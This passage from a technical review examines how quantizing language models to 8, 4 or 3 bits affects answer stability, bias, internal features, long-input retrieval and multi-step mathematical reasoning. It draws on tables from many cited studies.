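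The groups of near-original copies contain only 17 and 16 models, too few to rule out a modest relationship. Some authors also have a commercial interest because they work at ByteShape, which made some of the copies tested. But *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It added increasing noise to six models and found that accuracy held while KL divergence stayed below 0.01, then fell roughly linearly. Small disturbances mostly change which questions a model answers correctly, and large ones also reduce how many.

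### Reshuffled guesses or lost ability

A skeptic can therefore say that flips are random changes on questions the model could not reliably answer. For brain compute estimates, this objection matters more than the flip rate. A machine that still gets 70% of questions right, but a different 70%, is no less capable, so random flips alone are no reason to shrink a precision discount.

Lost ability should also show up in other ways. More answers should change than would change without quantization, and losses should outnumber gains by more than chance would explain. Some losses should be on questions that the original model answered confidently, and they should persist when someone rewords the question or samples several answers. Losses may also cluster in particular kinds of question.

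Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) checked several of these traces in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*. They used two Cloudflare models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, that pick one option from a fixed list. They first measured how many of 2,400 decisions changed when they restarted the server, switched the software that runs the model, or altered other settings that should not matter. Between 0 and 0.92% did. Quantization to 4 bits changed 3.5% to 5.8% of decisions, well above that noise. Quantization to 8 bits changed 0.9% to 2.1%, and the lower end of that range is hard to tell from the noisiest restarts.

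They then sorted the changes on a larger set of 31,275 questions. The last column below gives the typical gap between losses and gains if each flip were a fair coin toss, which is the square root of the number of flips:

| Model and format | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong | Net loss | Typical gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, 8-bit GGUF | 83 | 82 | 18 | 1 | 13 |
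| 9B, FP8 | 193 | 129 | 52 | 64 | 18 |
| 9B, 4-bit GGUF | 527 | 413 | 168 | 114 | 31 |
| 9B, NVFP4 | 769 | 472 | 185 | 297 | 35 |
| 27B, 8-bit GGUF | 126 | 104 | 34 | 22 | 15 |
| 27B, FP8 | 241 | 208 | 71 | 33 | 21 |
| 27B, 4-bit GGUF | 436 | 430 | 134 | 6 | 29 |
| 27B, NVFP4 | 762 | 560 | 180 | 202 | 36 |

(Comparing losses with gains in this way is the idea behind McNemar's test, which *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) applies to changed answers on arithmetic problems.)

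The coin-toss account fits the 4-bit GGUF copy of the larger model very closely. Of the 1,000 answers that changed, 436 got worse and 430 got better. The account does not fit NVFP4, whose net losses in both models are more than five times what chance would typically produce. The NVFP4 copies are W4A4, so their losses are more direct evidence about 4-bit arithmetic than those of the GGUF copies. The losses are still small, at 0.95 points of accuracy for the smaller model and 0.65 for the larger.

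The confidence data mostly support the skeptic. The original gave its top answer a probability below 0.7 on only about a sixth of the questions, but those questions accounted for 79% to 90% of the changes in the four 4-bit copies. Where the larger model was at least 90% confident, NVFP4 changed 28 of 19,233 answers. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites a similar, earlier finding by Proskurina and colleagues that 4-bit rounding mainly lowers a model's confidence in the right answer where that confidence was already low.

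These results all come from multiple-choice questions, which can miss lost knowledge. Dutta and colleagues also ran tests that required written answers. The table shows their results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model under the same bitsandbytes 4-bit scheme, as percentages of all questions. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores and flip rates.

| Test | Form of answer | Original score | Flips | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
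|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Four options | 63.2 | 5.7 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| HellaSwag | Four options | 82.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| TriviaQA | Short written answer | 75.4 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| GSM8K | Worked solution | 43.3 | 18.3 | 8.7 | 9.6 |

GSM8K has by far the most flips, with slightly more gains than losses. Lucky guesses are rarely correct, so the original model must have been able to solve many of the problems that only its copy got right. The rounding changed which attempts succeeded. Long answers also give a small disturbance more chances to alter the result. *Exact on Paper* (2026), which studies shortcuts in serving software rather than rounding, found that the length of a written answer predicted changes about as well as the model's margin did.

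On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, losses outnumber gains by nearly two to one. The ratio is similar on HellaSwag, so the imbalance is not limited to recall. It is much larger for rarer facts.

### Changes that cluster by group

In tests of social bias, balanced totals can hide losses for particular people. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models with five quantized copies of each on 13 sets of questions about bias. On one set of multi-turn conversations, 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased, but the overall bias score did not change significantly. On two multiple-choice sets, 13% to 14% of responses changed.

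Uncertainty again accounts for much of this, as uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. When Hua and colleagues trained models to be less certain before quantizing them, more answers changed.

However, significant changes were more common than chance alone would produce. They appeared in 17.8% of comparisons of overall bias scores, where chance would produce about 5%, and 11.4% remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Bias worsened by as much as 18.6% for some social groups and improved by as much as 14.1% for others. Those are the extremes of many comparisons, so they probably overstate the typical effect. They also concern fairness more than capability, but they show how a total can stay the same when a real deterioration in one place is offset by an improvement in another.

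### Damage to internal features

Quantization can also change a model's internal workings before any change appears in its scores. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, looked for these changes using a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to a recognizable pattern in the text. Duan ran the original and quantized models on the same text and correlated each feature's activity between the two. Duan counted a feature as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9 and as damaged if it was below 0.5.

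Rounding Gemma-2-2B to 7 bits improved its perplexity by 5.6%, yet 18.7% of the active features did not survive. At 6 bits, only 51.3% survived. The rest all fell between the two thresholds, so rounding had blurred them but not destroyed them. Perplexity at 6 bits was 4.0% worse or 3.5% better, depending on how Duan divided the text.

This is weak evidence of lost ability. Duan used plain rounding on two small models and did not test whether blurred features made either worse at anything. Even unrounded, Gemma had a perplexity of 459 by one method and 46 by the other, so high that a small improvement means little. *Saying, Not Knowing* offers the untested hypothesis that a model may still use blurred features one at a time but fail when it must combine many of them to reconstruct the meaning of a rare word.

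### Longer written answers

MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by GPT-4, is closer to ordinary use. Each of its 80 tasks has two turns, the second building on the first, and scores are out of ten. Dutta and colleagues found the clearest decline in their 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The original scored 7.43, and its three 4-bit copies scored between 6.80 and 7.02. Second-turn scores fell most, from 7.35 to 6.39 under GPTQ.

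Part of this decline is probably noise in the grading. The 8-bit GPTQ copy of the same model flipped only 0.26% of its MMLU answers, yet its score fell by 0.2, to 7.23. One 4-bit copy of the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.3 above its original. The 70-billion-parameter model's losses of 0.4 to 0.6 are only a little larger than these changes. Lee and colleagues' hand check also showed that GPT-4's grades on this test can be wrong.

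Dutta and colleagues also read the large model's replies, comparing the original with 8-bit and 4-bit copies whose MMLU scores were within a point of the original's. They describe ten of about thirty tasks where they saw problems. When asked to begin a story with a given sentence, the 4-bit copy began with something else. When told to start every sentence with an A, it wrote loosely connected sentences and capitalized the second word of each. The 8-bit copy's replies fell between the other two models' in quality. The researchers acknowledge that their reading is subjective and may not be representative, but it does identify failures to follow an instruction throughout a reply, which one-letter answers cannot reveal.

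## Controlled tests on long inputs

Some 4-bit models that do well on tests with short inputs fail badly when the input is long. The main study used inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. The 8-bit copies lost very little on average, while several 4-bit copies lost more than 15 points on a retrieval test and one lost 59. But another model of nearly the same size lost nothing under the same 4-bit method. At least one model from 2026 loses little at 4 bits even with a million tokens of input. The damage depends heavily on the model and the rounding method as well as on the number of bits.

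### What short tests leave out

Scripts that measure perplexity usually cut the text into windows of 1,000 or 2,000 tokens, so the model can't use anything further back. The window has a large effect on the score: Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Perplexity*, found that widening it from 16 to 1,024 tokens lowered perplexity by 57% to 62%. Benchmark questions are short too. Earlier studies of quantized models rarely used inputs above 2,000 tokens, according to Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*

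Measuring perplexity on longer inputs may not reveal the damage either. When Cheng and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B inputs of 1,024 tokens, its 4-bit AWQ copy had a perplexity of 15.2 and the original 13.8, a gap of 10%. At 8,192 tokens the perplexities fell to 12.6 and 11.2, and the gap was 12%. A model can predict most words of ordinary text from the last few sentences, so it could lose the ability to use a passage 50,000 tokens back with hardly any change in perplexity. Detecting such a loss requires questions whose answers appear only in the distant passage.

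*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, found that quantizing to NVFP4 lowered scores on short tests by 0.6 points for a 375-billion-parameter model and 1.1 points for a 32-billion-parameter one. It adds that these tests do not establish accuracy at the longest inputs the models accept. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes measuring a quantized model's KL divergence from the original over sequences of 32,768 tokens.

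### Finding a fact in 128,000 tokens

Mekala and colleagues compared five models with five quantized copies of each on about 9,700 examples. They used Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen-2.5 with 7, 32 and 72 billion. FP8 (W8A8) and GPTQ (W8A16) stored the weights in 8 bits, while AWQ, a second version of GPTQ and the bitsandbytes library's NF4 stored them in 4 bits (all W4A16). The team took most copies ready-made from public libraries and did not tune the methods further.

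Their main English test, RULER, hides labelled values in a long text and asks for whatever stands under a given label. The table shows accuracy for a typical model and task, calculated from the regression that Mekala and colleagues fitted to the RULER answers:

| Method | 8,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (16-bit) | 99.6 | 78 | 60 |
| GPTQ, 8-bit | 99.2 | 78 | 59 |
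| FP8 | 98.4 | 77 | 55 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 99.2 | 77 | 52 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 98.3 | 72 | 46 |
| NF4 | 99.2 | 64 | 32 |

At 8,000 tokens nearly every answer is right, which leaves little room to tell the copies apart. NF4 and 4-bit GPTQ are clearly behind at 64,000 tokens, and AWQ is too at 128,000. The 8-bit differences are not statistically significant at either longer length. The plain averages are somewhat less extreme than these fitted figures, with a largest loss of 23 points at 128,000 tokens. The regression assumes each method hurts all five models equally, so its significance tests don't indicate how well the pattern would hold for a sixth model.

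Averaged over all the tests and models, AWQ lost 1.8 points, 4-bit GPTQ 2.7 and NF4 6.9, while both 8-bit methods lost less than 1. (The paper's introduction gives 0.2 for FP8 and 0.8 for 8-bit GPTQ, but its results section gives the reverse. The tables slightly favor the results section, since FP8 did worse than 8-bit GPTQ on RULER and a story-writing test, though slightly better on the other three.) These averages understate the retrieval losses because two of the five tests have short inputs and changed little. No method lost more than about 2 points on the biography or story-writing test, and AWQ and 4-bit GPTQ followed slightly more of the story instructions than the original models.

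### Languages other than English

ONERULER repeats the retrieval test in 26 languages. Half of its questions have one correct value hidden in the text, while the rest have only decoys and the right response is that the value is missing. At 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, the 4-bit methods lost 2.1 to 4.6 points in English. NF4 lost 14 points in the other widely used languages and 8.4 in Hindi, Sesotho, Swahili and Tamil, which have fewer Wikipedia articles. The 8-bit copies stayed within 2 points of the originals in every group.

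Most of this apparent language effect comes from the NF4 copy of Llama-3.1-70B. Weighted by the number of languages, NF4's losses average about 13 points across the five models. Llama-3.1-70B's loss of 59 points accounts for about 12 of those 13, and the other four models lost about 1 point on average. In the regression, AWQ and 4-bit GPTQ reduced the odds of a right answer by 14% to 16%, both in English and in the four languages with fewer articles. The English loss is not statistically significant for any method, but only 1/26 of the data is in English.

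### One method on two similar models

Under NF4, Llama-3.1-70B lost 59 points on ONERULER (66 in the paper's appendix), while Qwen-2.5-72B gained 0.6. Answering more often that the value is missing can't fully explain Llama's loss, because a model that always gave that answer would be right on half the questions, and a model that has lost 59 points can be right on at most 41%. But the same quantized Llama lost only 3 to 10 points on RULER, so it could still find values in long English texts.

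Under NF4, Llama-3.1-8B lost 30.7 points on RULER and Qwen-2.5-7B lost 29.7, but on ONERULER NF4 gave Llama-3.1-8B its best results of any method. Qwen-2.5-72B was unharmed by NF4 on ONERULER but lost 10.3 points on RULER under 4-bit GPTQ. The loss therefore depends on the combination of model, method and task, and an average over five models describes none of them well.

Other studies confirm how much the quantization method matters at a fixed bit width. *CAGE* (2025) reports RULER scores for Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. The original model scored 88.3, plain rounding 41.5, GPTQ 65.1 and the best form of quantization-aware training 73.2. Some of the remaining 15-point loss may come from the additional training, which the original did not go through. In *AlignQuant* (2026), a small Llama model answering questions about 64,000-token texts scored 48.8 at full precision,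 41.7 with AWQ and 48.1 with a method that gives more bits to sensitive parts of each weight matrix. *RSQ* (Sung, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) improved one long-input score by 3 points without adding bits, by making the rounding most accurate for the tokens that receive the most attention.

The best copies are more informative than the average ones for setting a precision discount, because if one method preserves an ability at 4 bits, a failure under another method doesn't show that the ability needs more than 4 bits. But an untested 4-bit copy could still score dozens of points below the original on long inputs.

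### Reasoning about whole books

Retrieval tests require little more than finding a passage. NoCHA, the hardest long-input test that Mekala and colleagues used, gives the model a book of up to 128,000 tokens and two similar claims about it, one true and one false. The model gets credit only if it judges both correctly, so guessing would score 25%.

None of the five quantization methods changed scores significantly, but the original models averaged only about 30%. Even a complete loss of the ability to reason about books would have lowered that average by only about 5 points, so the test can't show that this ability survives quantization. Mekala and colleagues also describe steeper losses on books above 75,000 tokens, but their regression found no significant effect of this kind.

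Llama-3.1-70B lost 11.1 points on NoCHA under 8-bit GPTQ, one of the larger individual losses on that test, but showed no similar loss on the retrieval tests. The team had already replaced this model's default 8-bit recipe because it reduced accuracy, so imperfect rounding is a plausible cause.

### Position errors and values rounded to zero

Mekala and colleagues suggest that small errors in how a model represents position may build up over a long text. Many language models represent a token's position by rotating its query and key vectors by an angle that depends on that position. The difference between two tokens' angles then reflects the distance between them.

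The direct evidence comes from models extended beyond their original input length. *Rethinking RoPE Scaling in Quantized LLM* (2025) tested Llama-2-7B, built for 4,096 tokens, after extending it with YaRN, a method that rescales the angles. With an eightfold extension, the 4-bit AWQ copy's perplexity was about 1.6% higher than the unquantized model's at both 2,048 and 16,384 tokens. With a 32-fold extension and no further training, it was 28% higher at 32,768 tokens and 62% higher at 131,072. The unquantized model was already failing by then, as its perplexity had risen from 2.4 to between 4.1 and 5.4. *Q-ROAR* (2025) also reports clear losses with extension and only modest damage without it.

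This interaction can't explain why Llama-3.1-70B collapsed and Qwen-2.5-72B didn't. Mekala and colleagues had to extend the Qwen models with YaRN to use them above 32,000 tokens, while the Llama models accepted 128,000 tokens without it.

Another possible cause is that rounding turns small numbers into zero, as it did with 0.04 in the worked example of 4-bit rounding. In *Enhancing Computation Efficiency in Large Language Models through Weight and Activation Quantization* (2023), setting only the smallest weights to zero raised perplexity, while rounding the larger ones and keeping the small ones exact did much less harm. *CrossQuant* (2024) finds that Llama models keep their accuracy only if rounding turns no more than about 1% of their activations into zeros. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that NVFP4 rounded as many as 40% of the values in some layers to zero, and that keeping sensitive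 layers at higher precision improved training.

These studies support rounding to zero as a general source of error, but none of them tests whether the error grows with input length. Mekala and colleagues' results also fit the idea poorly, because NF4 did worst even though its closely spaced levels near zero should protect small weights.

### Rounding the key-value cache

Mekala and colleagues' methods round weights and, in FP8, activations. Rounding the key-value cache is a separate way to damage performance on long inputs, and the mechanism is better understood. For each earlier token *i*, the model computes a score sᵢ by multiplying the current query by that token's key. It then converts the scores into attention weights:

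aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The output is the average of the stored values, weighted by aᵢ. An error ε in one score multiplies that token's weight, relative to the others, by exp(ε), so an error of 1 makes it 2.7 times as large. Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *D-Quant* that errors in the values enter only after this step, and that the averaging partly cancels them.

*OSCAR* (2026) compared the effects of quantizing keys and values in Qwen3-8B, using text that followed 64,000 tokens of context. Storing the values in 2 bits left perplexity at 8.2, while storing the keys in 2 bits raised it to 23.3.

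Longer inputs also contain more wrong candidates whose scores an error could raise. If the errors were independent and followed a bell curve, the largest of n errors would grow roughly as √(2 ln n), so it would be only 14% larger at 128,000 tokens than at 8,000. The extra candidates should therefore do the most harm where the right token's lead was already small.

Easy tests miss this damage too. *E8 Lattice Key Quantization for Low-Bit KV-Cache Compression* (2026) reports 100% accuracy with a 2-bit cache for finding one fact in up to 16,000 tokens. Dzikanyanga, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *High-accuracy Low-Bit KV-Cache Quantization via Local Distribution Restoration* that a 1-bit cache lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on the harder RULER tasks from 84.2% to 47.8%. They trace the loss to the model misranking its top candidates for the next token. Correcting those rankings at the riskiest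 steps restored the score to 83.2%, which suggests that most of the loss was not permanent.

In *NVFP4-MLA*, Ni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K3. They reduced the stored cache and the multiplications in attention to 4 bits, so the test covers low-precision arithmetic as well as storage. They ran RULER and MRCR at 128,000 tokens. In MRCR, the model must retrieve one of several similar passages from a long conversation. They also used AA-LCR, whose questions span several long documents, and AIME, a set of short competition problems in mathematics.

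| Model | Cache and attention | RULER | MRCR | AA-LCR | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16-bit | 93.0 | 36.4 | 52.5 | 87.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8-bit | 92.7 | 37.2 | 52.6 | 87.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4-bit, plain | 90.5 | 29.5 | 46.1 | 73.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4-bit, corrected | 92.8 | 37.0 | 51.9 | 85.9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 16-bit | 97.0 | 85.0 | 81.8 | 96.2 |
| Kimi-K3 | 8-bit | 97.1 | 84.4 | 82.2 | 95.6 |
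| Kimi-K3 | 4-bit, plain | 96.0 | 75.2 | 77.3 | 87.7 |
| Kimi-K3 | 4-bit, corrected | 97.1 | 84.1 | 82.3 | 96.2 |

Plain 4-bit rounding lowers scores by 4 to 10 points on MRCR and AA-LCR but by only 1 or 2 on RULER, where both models score above 90%. Losses on AIME are as large or larger, even though its questions are short. The models write long solutions, which also fill the cache.

The corrected version stores the rounding error of 64 especially sensitive channels, out of 576 per token, as a second 4-bit number, which removes nearly all of the loss. The unusually large values in these channels are a more likely cause of the loss than position errors. The channels carry the position signal in DeepSeek-R1, but Kimi-K3 has the same layout with no position signal in it and shows the same kind of loss.

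"Four bits" is again a slight understatement. DeepSeek-R1's cache takes about 5 bits per number with the scales and the correction included, and the software keeps the running sums in 32 bits. All the authors work at Nvidia and are evaluating its format and chips.

### Interference between similar items

Long texts usually contain many similar items as well as many tokens. Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati (2026), in *Compress and Forget*, separated the two with prompts of a few hundred tokens at most. Each prompt repeatedly updates one fact about a person, such as a mood or a favorite color, and then asks for the latest value. The model has to ignore up to 95 outdated ones. The table shows results for word answers at the number of updates chosen as most informative for each model:

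| Model | Updates | 16-bit | 8-bit | NF4 | Right to wrong under NF4 | Wrong to right under NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64 | 81.0 | 80.0 | 68.3 | 40 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 16 | 44.0 | 42.2 | 37.4 | 129 | 50 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 8 | 61.8 | 57.6 | 54.0 | 54 | 15 |

Losses and gains nearly cancelled on multiple-choice tests, but they do not here. Among Qwen's 42 flips, losses exceed gains by 38. If each flip were a coin toss, the gap would typically be about 6 in either direction. The 8-bit losses are smaller, and are statistically significant for Mistral and Phi but not for Qwen. Almost every wrong answer, at any precision, was one of the outdated values. Under NF4, the share of all word questions answered with an outdated value rose from 21.5% to 24.6%.

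Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati chose the numbers of updates partly to avoid scores near 0% or 100%, so the table shows the effect near its strongest. In a regression over all the levels, NF4's disadvantage still grows with the number of updates when the answers are words, but the trend reverses when they are numbers.

The researchers infer that rounding blurs the distinctions between words of similar meaning but does not affect arbitrary numbers. This explanation fits the errors, but they did not examine the models' internal representations. Averaging over all the questions hides the effect almost completely, with Qwen falling only from 97.6% to 96.5% and Phi rising from 57.2% to 59.5%. The result may be specific to NF4 and small models, since the study tested no other 4-bit method and no model above about 7 billion parameters.

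### Newer models at a million tokens

The best recent long-input result comes from Nvidia. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports RULER scores at one million tokens of 94.7 for the 16-bit model and 94.0 for the NVFP4 version, which keeps its key-value cache in 8 bits. The two runs used different versions of the serving software, and RULER mostly tests retrieval. Even so, a loss of only 0.7 points at eight times the length Mekala and colleagues used is hard to reconcile with the idea that long inputs inherently require more than 4 bits per weight.

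Nemotron 3 Ultra also replaces many of its attention layers with layers that summarize the preceding text in a running state of fixed size. Rounding that state creates a different risk. *ReplaySSM* (2026) stored it in NVFP4 and found losses with long outputs but not with 130,000-token prompts. On MMLU-Pro, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B scored 5 points lower than with a full-precision state on the questions with the shortest answers, and 29 points lower on those with the longest. On difficult mathematics problems, the gap grew from 8 points to 66. Questions that need longer answers are usually harder, which may account for part of the increase.

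## Controlled tests of multi-step reasoning

Tests only partly support the idea that lost precision could do the most damage in multi-step reasoning, where one wrong step can spoil a long solution. Reasoning models, which write out long solutions before they answer, show no detectable loss at 8 bits and lose one or two points out of a hundred with 4-bit weights. Small models and 3-bit copies lose far more. Accuracy probably falls more on hard problems than on easy ones, but most tests have too few hard problems to measure a loss of a few points. Models that work as agents, calling tools over many turns, mostly keep their final scores at 4 bits, even when they make many more mistakes along the way.

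### How small errors could add up

Suppose a solution takes t steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and any failure ruins the result. The whole solution then succeeds with probability pᵗ:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at which half succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% | 138 steps |

A drop in accuracy per step from 99.9% to 99.5% cuts the length of task a model can complete half the time to a fifth, but a test of single steps would hardly detect it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the last column as ln(0.5) / ln(p). They assume that every step has the same independent chance of success and that the model never corrects a mistake.

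The second assumption is weaker, because models can catch their own errors. If a model with 99.5% success per step catches and fixes 80% of its errors, only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and its success over 100 steps returns to 90%. Quantization would then do serious harm only if it caused many more errors or made the model worse at catching them.

Sinha and colleagues tested unquantized models on a task that needs no planning, keeping a running total of numbers looked up in a list. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B got nearly every first step right but made a mistake within 15 steps in more than half of its runs. Planting errors in the record of earlier turns made later errors more likely, so the simple formula is too optimistic for models that answer without written reasoning. Models that reasoned in writing first were not affected by their earlier mistakes.

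Rounding can set off a chain of errors in two ways. It can change a token, and the model then continues from different text. If the key-value cache is rounded, numerical errors can also build up before any token changes. *KVarN* (2026) describes how an error in one layer alters the keys and values of the next, and eventually those of later tokens. But *Quantizing Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work on self-recovery to caution that distortions in generated text don't necessarily keep growing.

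### Reasoning models at 8, 4 and 3 bits

Liu and colleagues tested seven reasoning models. Six had learned from solutions written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and the seventh, QwQ-32B, had learned through reinforcement learning. The five tests were GSM8K's school arithmetic, the 500 competition-style problems of MATH-500, 120 harder problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME-120), graduate-level science questions and programming tasks. The table shows average scores:

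| Model | 16-bit | W8A8 | 4-bit weights | 3-bit weights | W4A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | 48.7 | 48.3 | 47.4 | 32.1 | 38.4 |
| Qwen, 7B | 63.3 | 64.2 | 62.2 | 56.5 | 52.9 |
| Llama, 8B | 59.7 | 59.6 | 56.3 | 46.3 | 53.9 |
| Qwen, 14B | 71.9 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 66.6 | 67.4 |
| Qwen, 32B | 74.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 71.3 | 72.2 |
| QwQ, 32B | 78.0 | 78.2 | 76.5 | 72.8 | 77.2 |
| Llama, 70B | 74.1 | 74.4 | 71.5 | 66.9 | 70.7 |

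(The weight-only columns use AWQ. The W8A8 and W4A4 columns use FlatQuant, which transforms weights and activations to make them easier to round, and they also round the key-value cache to the same width.)

Liu and colleagues count a loss of up to 1 point as lossless, 1 to 3 points as fair and 3 or more as risky. They conclude that W8A8 is lossless with the best method for each model, that 4-bit weights are nearly lossless, and that 3-bit weights are risky. "Nearly lossless" understates the loss for the two Llama models, which dropped 3.4 and 2.6 points with 4-bit weights.

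The W4A4 column is the most relevant to a precision discount because it is the only one with 4-bit arithmetic. The two 32-billion-parameter models lost only 2.3 and 0.8 points, while the two smallest lost about 10. The 70-billion-parameter Llama lost 3.4 points under FlatQuant but 31 in the MXFP4 format.

Quantization reduced accuracy more on harder problems, by up to four times as much according to Liu and colleagues. The W4A4 copy of Qwen-32B lost nothing on GSM8K, 1.4 points on MATH-500 and 4.2 on AIME-120. Weight-only 4-bit copies made with AWQ and GPTQ also lost more on harder problems, averaging 0.6 points on GSM8K and 3.1 on AIME-120 across the six models with at least 7 billion parameters. Individual AIME-120 results varied widely, from a gain of 5 points for Qwen-7B to a loss of 11.7 for Llama-70B, both under GPTQ.

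### What 120 problems can show

Much of that variation could be chance. For a model that solves a share a of n problems, the standard error of its score is

√(a(1 − a) / n).

A score of 45% on 120 problems has a standard error of 4.5 points. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error of 6.4 points, so even Llama-70B's loss of 11.7 points is less than two standard errors. Qwen-32B's loss of 4.2 points amounts to five problems. Testing the original and quantized versions on the same problems removes only some of the noise, because the software picks tokens partly at random and a model may solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. The published AIME-120 scores all correspond to whole numbers of problems, which is consistent with a single run.

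A 1-point loss is therefore too small to detect in one run of AIME-120. The average over all five tests varies less, but its standard error of about 1.3 points is still larger than the 1-point limit for calling a copy lossless. An 80% chance of detecting a true 1-point loss at the 5% significance level would require about 39,000 independent answers from each model.

Pooling the models gives clearer results, which suggest a small real loss with 4-bit weights and little or none at 8 bits. Liu and colleagues used AWQ and GPTQ to make fourteen copies with 4-bit weights. Thirteen had a lower average score than their originals, and the mean loss across the fourteen was 1.6 points. Of the twenty W8A8 copies, ten scored higher than their originals and ten lower. Copies of the same model share one original score, so these comparisons are not fully independent.

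### Larger losses in small chat models

*Quantization Meets Reasoning* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. The first version of the paper reports that 4-bit weights lowered three Llama-3 models' scores on MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 is drawn, by an average of 11.3% and by as much as 32.4%. These are percentages of the original score, but they do not match the scores published in the paper. The 32.4% figure is for a 1-billion-parameter model whose score fell from 18.6 to 14.9, a loss of 20%. The average loss recalculated from the scores is 14.7%, or 4.6 points.

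The later version adds Qwen2.5 models and more tests. Across seven models and three methods, the average relative loss is 7% on GSM8K and 15% on MATH. That average includes 8-bit SmoothQuant, which cost almost nothing. The 4-bit copies alone lost 10% and 23%. The scores on MATH show where the losses lie:

| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit SmoothQuant | 4-bit AWQ | 4-bit GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.0 | 24.0 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
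| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43.7 | 43.5 | 25.6 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.3 | 63.5 | 56.0 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.5 | 72.0 | 69.8 | 69.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 20.6 | 21.0 | 16.2 | 15.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.8 | 45.7 | 40.8 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.7 | 50.3 | 46.4 | 46.0 |

Differences in model size and bit width explain most of the disagreement with Liu and colleagues. Both teams found that 8-bit quantization was harmless and that small models lose more accuracy. For models with 7 billion parameters, their results nearly agree even at 4 bits. The quantized Qwen models lost 2.6 to 2.9 points on MATH in one study and 2.0 to 3.6 points on MATH-500 in the other.

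The kind of model matters too. At 1.5 billion parameters, 4-bit AWQ lowered the score of the chat model that Li and colleagues tested by 18 points, but it lowered the score of the reasoning model that Liu and colleagues tested by only 1.8. Liu's model had learned to write long solutions with room to check and revise, which fits the idea that it corrects many of the extra errors caused by quantization. Other differences could also contribute. For example, Li's team first trained every model to write its solutions in numbered steps, using different procedures for the originals and the quantized copies.

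Li and colleagues had a panel of five language models find the first wrong step in each of 9,908 failed solutions. Quantization mainly added mistakes of method and calculation, with fewer misunderstandings of the problem, and the mistakes tended to come early. The researchers then trained the 4-bit models on 332 examples aimed at these mistakes, which took three to five minutes on one GPU and brought the models back toward their original scores. So little training could hardly have retaught the models the mathematics, so most of the ability had probably survived quantization. This result is not evidence about other abilities, because the examples were all mathematical.

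### Longer solutions and abandoned answers

A quantized model can also keep its score by generating more tokens. Each additional token takes another pass through the network, so a model that needs 10% more tokens performs roughly 10% more operations, which offsets part of the savings from using lower-precision operations.

Liu and colleagues found that solutions did not get longer where the loss of accuracy was small. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) found a modest increase in length in two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B. The 4-bit copies of these models wrote solutions 4% to 14% longer on average with the more careful methods, and 43% longer with plain rounding. At 3 bits, solutions were 19% to 60% longer for the larger model and up to 292% longer for the smaller. The samples were small, with 100 questions per test and 30 for AIME.

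The same experiments include a loss that standard benchmarks miss. A 3-bit AWQ copy of Qwen3-4B lost 3.3 points on average on HellaSwag and two other general tests, but 26.8 on tests of mathematics, code and other reasoning. Plain rounding to 4 bits had a similar effect on the smaller model, which gained 1.7 points on the general tests and lost 11.3 on the others. The more careful 4-bit methods left no consistent gap between the two groups of tests.

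Some of the worst losses happen because the model's self-correction goes wrong. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) tested the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model on MATH-500. Under 3-bit AWQ, its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 47.0%, and its average solution grew from 5,200 tokens to 23,400. The team used a language model to sort the errors, after tuning it to agree with human judgments more than 95% of the time. In 139 of its 265 failures (52%), the quantized model had reached the right answer and then abandoned it, compared with 19 of 72 failures (26%) for the original. This pattern depends on the quantization method. Under 3-bit GPTQ, the model abandoned right answers in 39 of about 142 failures (27%), so most of the extra errors were of other kinds.

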